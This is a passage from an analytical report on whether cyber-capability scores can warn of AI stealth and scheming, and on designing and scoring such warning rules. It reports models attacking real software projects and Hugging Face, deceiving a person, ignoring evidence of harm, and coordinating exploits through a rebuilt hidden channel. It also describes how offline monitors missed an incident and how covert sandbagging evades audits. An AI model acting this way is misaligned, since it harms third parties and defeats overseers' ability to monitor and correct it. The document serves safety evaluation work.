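The argument that the models were reckless rather than scheming is that everything they did served their assigned task. An attack on a public software project makes little sense for a schemer, since it risks exposure for a flag that has no value after the test. Some of the models were also inclined to quit. When Anthropic replayed the internal research model's incident with a command for ending the task without penalty, the model used it every time within four turns of discovering that its target had shut down. At a later point in the incident, it used the command in 40% of replays.

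Mythos 5's response to reminders also looks more like poor self-control than a plan. It stopped immediately in 90% of replays when a reminder of the task's scope was the last thing it read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. A model with a settled hidden aim would have little reason to follow a rule and then drift from it a few turns later.

The test set-up can't fully explain the attacks. The blogger Willison calls them "entirely unsurprising", given that AISI had allowed internet access and disabled the filters against hacking. AISI also found that, in some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. But Mythos 5 sometimes misbehaved even when it had what it needed to solve the task properly, and other models behaved differently in the same position. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub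 project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of Anthropic's replays from one point in the record, compared with 0–13% for three other models.

The case for seeing Mythos 5's behavior as an early sign of scheming starts from Balesni and colleagues' three conditions, which are that the behavior is misaligned, covert and strategic. Developers do not intend a model to finish a task regardless of the harm to other people, and Mythos 5 pursued that objective through a long plan that depended on deceiving someone. On this view, the only missing element is treating its overseers as another obstacle, and the private-note result suggests that the model may have begun to do so.

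Oversight can also fail when a model isn't trying to deceive its overseers. Anthropic found that its offline monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they would have treated the model's insistence that everything was simulated as true. Training a model only against the misconduct its developer can see might also produce a model that misbehaves less visibly. The finding that the models had no wider goals is also uncertain because it relies heavily on what they wrote, and Anthropic has already had to withdraw one account of their motives that relied on the same kind of evidence.

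Recklessness explains these events better than scheming does. It accounts for why the models stayed on their tasks, why one readily gave up when it could, and why a recent reminder worked much better than an older one. Explaining them as scheming means assuming a hidden aim that none of the behaviour requires. But the reckless models still deceived a person and found reasons to disregard evidence of harm, and both habits would be useful to a model that was scheming.

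### What the incidents are evidence of

The incidents are strong evidence that the skills behind high cyber scores carry over to real systems. The attack on Hugging Face used at least three previously unknown vulnerabilities, so the model was not repeating a memorised exercise. The incidents also show that some models will cross legal and ethical limits to complete a task, without anyone asking them to. This is a serious risk for a developer that gives such models long tasks and broad access, whether or not any of them is scheming.

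These incidents are poor evidence of stealth. The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January and Anthropic did not find it until August, but nobody had been watching those runs for attacks on real systems, so the delay doesn't show that a model can evade a monitor. Anthropic found that its new live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably catch this kind of behaviour.

The incidents are also very weak evidence about hidden long-term aims. Each Claude run lasted about 10 to 34 hours and had one assigned goal, to attack something, so an aim that a model held across many tasks would have had little chance to appear. A model with such an aim would also have good reason to behave well in tests, so a clean record is only weak reassurance. A model with many incidents may simply be reckless, like Mythos 5.

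Evidence of a hidden aim would be more convincing if a model worked towards the same unassigned goal in unrelated tasks, or continued its misconduct after it could drop the task without penalty. Evaluators can easily test for the second behaviour by adding an exit command to every replay, as Anthropic did for its internal research model. They could then compare models with very different cyber scores to see whether the higher-scoring models are less likely to stop.

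## Setting a warning rule and judging whether it works

A hacking score might help a developer decide when to run fuller stealth and sabotage tests, even though it can't show that a model is scheming. It could also help the developer decide when to tighten oversight of a model that its own staff are using.

### What cyber thresholds trigger today

Developers wrote their cyber thresholds mainly with attackers in mind. The Frontier Model Forum lists six companies' thresholds as of January 2026, and most concern a model that helps unskilled people carry out sophisticated attacks or one that can carry out a whole attack by itself. The only reference to concealment in the list is Anthropic's phrase "hard-to-detect network intrusions", which refers to hiding from a network's defenders rather than from the model's developer.

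OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels of cyber capability. A model reaches High if it removes a bottleneck to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. It reaches Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a novel attack given only a high-level goal. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

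None of these frameworks appears to use a cyber result to trigger scheming tests. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, lists cybersecurity among the risks it formally tracks and puts sandbagging and undermining safeguards in a separate research category. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (2026) also lists cyber offence and loss of control as separate risks. In September, Anthropic reported hacking results and covert-capability results in different chapters of its system card, and it responded to Mythos 5.1's hacking skill by widening the safety margin on the public version's filters. Google's stealth threshold doesn't depend on cyber results either.

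OpenAI came closest to such a trigger with GPT-6 Astra. The company's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that early results meant it could no longer rule out the Critical level. OpenAI tightened controls at once, more than three weeks before it confirmed the finding. Until then, it had required its new misalignment monitoring only for training and evaluations that involved tools. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), the company extended this monitoring to every use of Astra with tools because of the cyber finding. OpenAI also required Astra to pass alignment evaluations before staff could use it widely as a coding agent. The July break-in at Hugging Face had already pushed the company toward stricter controls.

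These measures monitor the model or test how it tends to behave, but none tests its capacity for stealth. OpenAI's reason for them was that a model that is very good at hacking could do serious damage if it were misaligned, even without a malicious user. That argument would hold even if hacking and stealth were unrelated. A cyber threshold can therefore justify tighter oversight without forecasting anything, but using one to trigger stealth tests makes sense only if cyber scores carry some information about stealth.

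### Three possible rules

The simplest rule is a fixed cyber threshold, such as OpenAI's Critical level. Everyone knows in advance what would trigger it, and nobody has to estimate a trend. But once one model has crossed the threshold, nearly every later flagship model will too, so the alarm no longer helps identify which models to worry about. Evaluators can raise the threshold only while higher scores are possible on the test, and Astra already has a perfect score on ExploitBench.

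A second rule raises the alarm when a model hacks much better than the trend predicts for its release date. This rule stays useful as models improve. However, it can miss a slow rise, because stealth could reach a dangerous level without any single release standing out. Each jump also pulls the trend upwards, so the next one has to be larger to trigger the alarm.

The third rule gives a warning when the cyber residual, the part of a cyber score that general capability does not predict, jumps. This would pick out models that had improved at hacking in particular, but the residual is noisy. If a general index and a cyber index each have an independent standard error of 2 points, the residual has a standard error of about 2.8 points, and its change from one model to the next has a standard error of about 4 points. A jump would need to be nearly 8 points, or about seven months of progress at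 recent rates, to stand out from the noise. The residual also stays flat when a model improves at everything, and broad improvement is probably the most likely way for stealth to rise.

| Rule | Likely false alarms | Likely misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cyber threshold | Strong hackers that are easy to catch | Stealthy models that hack poorly |
| Jump above trend | Heavy cyber training, larger token budgets or better prompts | Steady growth in stealth with no jump in hacking |
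| Jump in the cyber residual | Heavy cyber training, or noise in either index | Broad advances that raise hacking, stealth and everything else together |

Anthropic's seven releases of 2026 show how easily a rule can look good in hindsight. Mythos Preview, Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2 set stealth records. A fixed threshold of 8 out of 16 capabilities on ExploitBench would have flagged all three, with two false alarms (Mythos 5 and Opus 5). A rule that flagged any model beating the previous best by at least 1.5 capabilities would probably have flagged only those three. But that result depends on choosing 1.5 after seeing the scores. A cut-off of 0.8 would also have flagged Mythos 5, and a cut-off of 2 would have missed Mythos 5.1.

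A jump above trend is probably the best of the three rules for deciding which models need fuller stealth tests. A fixed threshold is better for decisions about oversight, because the damage a model that is good at hacking could do doesn't shrink when other models catch up.

A trigger based on general capability might work better than all of them. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes a proposal by OpenAI's leaders that would require companies to show that their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to cross a set capability level. For the first level, the criteria would focus on how well people can monitor the model, because OpenAI finds that monitoring gets harder as capability grows. OpenAI's leaders propose measuring capability by combining perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, with other tests.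 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. A broad index like Epoch AI's would avoid some of these problems.

### Lead time

Lead time is how long before an event the alarm sounds. Here the event is a model reaching a stealth level that the developer chose in advance:

> lead time = date the model reaches the stealth level − date of the cyber alarm

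The alarm is useful only if the lead time is longer than the developer needs to run stealth tests and act on the results. If a developer runs both cyber and stealth tests on a finished model in the week before release, the cyber score gives no warning, because the stealth test will show the same danger directly a few days later. By then, staff may already have been using the model for weeks.

OpenAI raised its alarm about Astra 27 days before releasing the model. But a stealth warning should come before a model becomes harder to monitor. Astra was presumably harder to monitor than Sol before its release, so the lead time was shorter than 27 days and may have been negative.

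To get early warning, developers have to score checkpoints, the snapshots saved during training. Suppose that in a ten-week training run, hacking skill jumps in week 3 and stealth reaches the chosen level in week 8. Suppose also that the hacking tests take one week and the stealth tests that follow take two. A developer that scores a checkpoint every two weeks would detect the jump in the week 4 checkpoint and have the stealth results in week 7, with a week left to act. A developer that scores only the halfway checkpoint would have the stealth results in week 8, with no time left.

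It is unknown whether hacking ability rises first within a training run, and the order of gains across Anthropic's releases doesn't settle it. There is reason to look within runs, though, because OpenAI found that Astra's control over its written reasoning increased markedly during reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Earlier OpenAI models had not shown this pattern.

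Some of the work is already under way for other reasons. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends using training checkpoints to attack a company's own sandboxes and find their weak points. Those attacks could double as a hacking test. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a more direct check: the company now evaluates models during training, as well as before deployment, for how easy they are to monitor. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that the company tracks signs of misaligned behaviour across training steps and uses them to help decide whether to continue a run. A cyber alarm would be useful to OpenAI only if it revealed problems that these checks miss, or revealed them sooner.

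Lead time is also useless unless people have agreed how to use it. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* cites a timeline of the Hugging Face incident. According to that timeline, models in training began coordinating exploits weeks before the attack, after they were mistakenly given impossible tasks. OpenAI noticed when this caused an outage, patched the immediate flaws and resumed training. Within days, agents had rebuilt their communication channel, which they later used during the attack. A warning rule should therefore name who responds, which tests to run, and what restrictions apply until the results are in.

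### How far one alarm should move an evaluator

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that the next model will cross a chosen stealth threshold. A jump in hacking scores is 80% likely if the model will cross it and 40% likely if it won't. The evaluator then sees a jump in an early checkpoint:

> P(crosses, given a jump) = (0.20 × 0.80) / (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.40) = 0.16 / 0.48 ≈ 33%

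Out of 100 such models, 20 would cross the threshold, and 16 of those would show a jump. Another 32 jumps would come from the 80 models that stay below it. Two-thirds of the alarms would therefore be false, even though models that cross the threshold are twice as likely to show a jump as those that don't.

A 33% chance can still justify testing. Testing is worthwhile when the chance of a crossing is higher than the cost of testing divided by the loss that testing would prevent. If testing costs a quarter of that loss, it is worthwhile when the chance is above 25%. The evaluator would therefore not run the full tests at the starting estimate of 20%, but would run them after the jump to 33%.

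Without a jump, the chance of a crossing falls to 7.7% (0.04 / 0.52). The cyber result therefore changes the decision only if the break-even point lies between 7.7% and 33%. If stealth tests take so few resources, or a missed crossing would do so much harm, that the break-even point is 5%, the evaluator should test every model and doesn't need the rule. The largest developers are arguably already in this position. A cyber alarm is more likely to be useful for deciding how thoroughly to search, or when during training to start.

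Stronger measures need stronger evidence. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used for the inference it covers, and pausing a training run can cost far more. A 33% chance would not justify announcing that a model is dangerously stealthy, but a stealth test could provide much stronger evidence. If the test detected 90% of crossings and wrongly flagged 10% of other models, a positive result would raise the estimate from 33% to 82%, and a negative one would lower it to about 5%.

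The 80% and 40% figures must also account for what the evaluator already knows. If the evaluator already used the model's general capability to set the 20% estimate, and that capability mostly explains the jump, a jump might be 80% likely before a crossing and 70% likely otherwise. The estimate would then rise only to 22%.

### A low score is poor reassurance

In the same calculation, the absence of a jump cut the risk from 20% to 7.7%, but this is reassuring only if the model tried. Suppose half of the models that would cross the stealth threshold, and would otherwise have shown a jump, hide their hacking skill. A jump is then 40% likely before a crossing, the same as in any other model, so the risk estimate stays at 20% whether or not there is a jump.

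Audits can't yet rule out sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. After its sandbagging tests, OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't catch Astra reliably if the model tried to sandbag covertly.

A low score can mislead even when the model is honest, because some skills used in hiding have little to do with hacking. Mythos Preview was worse at hacking than Mythos 5 but better at controlling its written reasoning. In Astra, OpenAI found that this control increased along with the ability to act or answer without writing any reasoning. A model could plausibly gain both abilities without getting better at exploiting software, and a cyber test would not detect the change.

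The two possible mistakes also have very different consequences. If a developer runs an unnecessary stealth test because of a high score, it wastes some computing and staff time. If it skips the test because of a low score, it loses the check most likely to reveal that a model can hide what it does, and may give that model broad access. A developer can reasonably add tests when the cyber score is high, but it shouldn't skip any because the score is low.

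### Keeping score

To test whether a warning rule works, evaluators should record their predictions before release and before anyone runs the stealth tests. The record should state the checkpoint, the cyber tests and token budget, and how large a jump in score counts as a warning. It should also specify the stealth test, the monitor, the rate that counts as a crossing, and the predicted probability of a crossing. An outside body could hold a dated copy.

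Astra shows why the last part matters, because OpenAI's cyber alarm can be defended after the fact as either correct or false. It looks correct if the outcome is evading a monitor that reads only reasoning, and false if the outcome is evading a sensitive monitor that sees everything.

Once the stealth results are in, evaluators can count correct alarms, false alarms, misses and correct silences. To grade the probabilities as well, they can use the Brier score:

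> Brier score = average of (predicted probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the model crossed the threshold and 0 if it didn't, and a lower score is better. In the invented example, an evaluator who always predicted 20% would average 0.160, while one who used the cyber rule correctly would average 0.144, a small improvement. The evaluator would need about 54 unrelated models just to have an 80% chance of confirming that jumps are more common in models that cross the threshold. The rule should also have to beat forecasts based on past stealth rates and on general capability.

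The alarm can also affect the results used to judge it. If only flagged models get a thorough search for stealth prompts, evaluators will find more stealth in those models, and the rule will seem to work even if it is useless. A better search more than tripled Mythos Preview's measured stealth rate, so this bias could be large. Conversely, if an alarm leads a developer to install a better monitor, the flagged model's stealth rate will fall and a correct alarm will look false. Evaluators can avoid both problems by giving a random sample of unflagged models the same thorough search and by scoring every model against the monitor named in the original prediction.
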